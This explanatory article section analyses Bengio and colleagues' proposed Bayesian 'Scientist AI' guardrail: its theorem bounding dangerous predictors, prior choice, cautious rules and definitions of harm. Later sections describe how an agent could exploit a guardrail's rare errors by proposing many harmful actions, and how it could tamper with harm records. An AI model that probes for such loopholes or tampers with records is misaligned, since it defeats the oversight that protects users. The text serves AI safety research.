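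The researchers also tested a guardrail that used the true probability of an explosion. Explosions still occurred in many games when it allowed actions with a risk of up to 10%. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of causing an explosion. A risk limit for single actions therefore has to depend on how many actions the agent will take.

The test conditions were favourable to the rules because the true pattern was always among the candidates, and there were few enough candidates to update each one. The game could not show whether a neural network would approximate the posterior well enough when the theories describe the real world.

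### What the 2026 argument proves

A network trained to approximate the posterior will never match it exactly. Most errors would be harmless, but a network that consistently underestimated one kind of harm could let an agent carry out a long, damaging plan. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask how likely training is to produce such a network.

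In this design, a program first labels the training text. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain source made this claim, and whether the claim is true becomes a separate question for the predictor. This should discourage the predictor from imitating what people say. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, so it may learn to forecast those effects but is not trained to bring them about.

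The guardrail compares the predicted odds of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer, and blocks the release if the increase is too large. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with this guardrail would still raise the odds of harm by more than a set limit, as judged by the exact posterior. Their theorem states that, at every stage of training:

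probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is defined by dividing the predictors that random starting weights can produce into bands with similar training loss, then taking the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If at most one predictor in a million were dangerous in every band, and training increased that share at most a hundredfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

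The theorem holds because the dangerous share in each band after training is at most C × R, so the average over all bands cannot be higher. The difficult part is showing that C and R are small, which the theorem does not do. The researchers assume that C is limited because training has no direct signal towards dangerous predictors. They conjecture that R is small and support this with a structural argument, but they have not yet established it for any specific scenario. The paper contains no experiments.

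A simpler result does not depend on the assumption about C. With enough computing power, the network approaches the exact posterior, and its guardrail becomes as safe as one based on that posterior. This result still assumes that the exact posterior is good enough, and it does not cover the imperfect networks that developers would have to use.

### The implicit prior behind the conjecture

R depends on the implicit prior over functions described earlier, which is the distribution of predictors that random starting weights produce. It does not depend on the explicit prior over theories that the designers write down. Designers could therefore choose the explicit prior very carefully and still get a dangerous predictor if the implicit prior favoured it. C measures how far training departs from the implicit prior among predictors with similar loss.

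Experiments with small networks give a rough idea of C. In the earlier comparison by Mingard and colleagues, unusual functions (those that did not appear in both samples) were almost 60 times as common among the trained networks as among the posterior draws. The comparison is imperfect because the results determined which functions counted as unusual, and none of the functions involved harm. But it shows that a rare group can become much more common without a signal rewarding it.

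A factor of 60 would hardly matter if R were as small as in the paper's example. There, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm to 100 users requires it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If each wrong approval had an independent 1% probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

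Assuming that errors are independent is the weak point, because one fault can cause thousands of errors. If a network's estimate of harm ignores the chatbot's reply, it predicts no increase in harm from any reply, and the guardrail approves all 10,000. Random networks tend to compute simple functions, and ignoring an input is simple. Training on questions about harm should penalise this fault, but R is the largest share in any band, including bands with a high loss. An appendix gives a finer bound that weights each band by how often training reaches it. It also includes the caveat that dangerous predictors may be much less rare if their errors hardly affect the loss.

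The argument is also limited to predictors trained from random weights. The researchers say that theirs would not start from a pretrained language model, but the short-term guardrail proposed in 2025 would. A pretrained model has already learned from human text, including text about deception, so even a convincing estimate of R for random weights would not apply to it.

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the conjecture by training many networks from different starting weights, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small. A search that found none would not prove the claim, because even if one network in a million were dangerous, a search of 1,000 would almost certainly find none.

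### Choosing the prior and computing the answer

The prior over theories depends on the language used to state them, because a theory that is short in one language may be long in another. In the two-theory example, making the second theory four bits shorter relative to the first raises its posterior from 10% to 64% and the average probability of harm from 3.1% to 19%. Making it four bits longer lowers the average to 0.3%. The cautious rule also depends on the language. With an α of 0.02, it uses a harm probability of 30% when the second theory is four bits shorter and 0.1% when it is four bits longer.

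In 2025, Bengio and colleagues left open which language to use for expressing theories and whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough between them. To address the worry that the prior might exclude the truth, they allow theories of any length. The 2026 paper adds that natural language, mathematics and computer code together can express every known scientific model. This makes it less likely that the true theory has a prior of exactly zero, but it does not make that prior large. The 2026 paper also measures safety against the posterior rather than the world. If the data and the prior give no hint of a hazard, an honest predictor will miss it.

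The researchers do most of the computation during training so that the network can answer quickly in use. The 2026 design also has a component that proposes a few relevant explanations for each question, and the predictor averages over them. Bengio and colleagues point out that the cautious rule is harder to approximate because it requires finding the worst plausible theory. A theory with a posterior probability of 1 in 1,000 may be the only one that predicts harm, but it has a 90% chance of being absent from 100 random draws.

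### Errors an agent can exploit

The network's remaining errors are more serious when an agent chooses the actions. According to the 2026 accuracy argument, confident mistakes become rare over the questions the network normally receives. Suppose the network wrongly rates one harmful action in 10,000 as safe. An agent that proposes 10,000 harmful actions and carries out any that are rated safe will carry out one on average. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

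Their later work addresses the problem only in part. The 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards and uses extra computation at run time as a defence. The 2026 paper recommends wider safety margins and withholding an answer when uncertainty is large, but its guarantee does not cover deliberately misleading questions. A safety margin helps only if someone knows how large the errors can be on the actions an agent would select, and those actions may be very different from the ones in a test set.

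### Saying what counts as harm

The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. A collision is easy to define for the overtaking car, but the harm from an AI agent might be harder to define, such as a loss of human oversight or a severe effect on users' mental health. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand an optimiser's search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human intentions. They argue that their definition need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and never serves as a training goal. The posterior can also cover several readings of the same instruction, so a plausible reading under which the action is harmful raises the estimate of harm.

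Data cannot always settle which reading is right. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the system records harm. As long as the records are correct, both theories fit the data equally well, and their relative probability stays the same as in the prior. Their predictions differ only if the recording fails, for example because an agent has tampered with it. With a small enough α, the cautious rule very probably keeps both theories until the recording fails. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt, whereas a guardrail that uses the average might allow it.

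The 2026 definition of risk also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. This is reasonable for a system that answers questions, but a car keeps moving when it gets no prediction. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a conservative fallback action. For the car behind the cyclist, that action might be braking, which is dangerous if a lorry is close behind.
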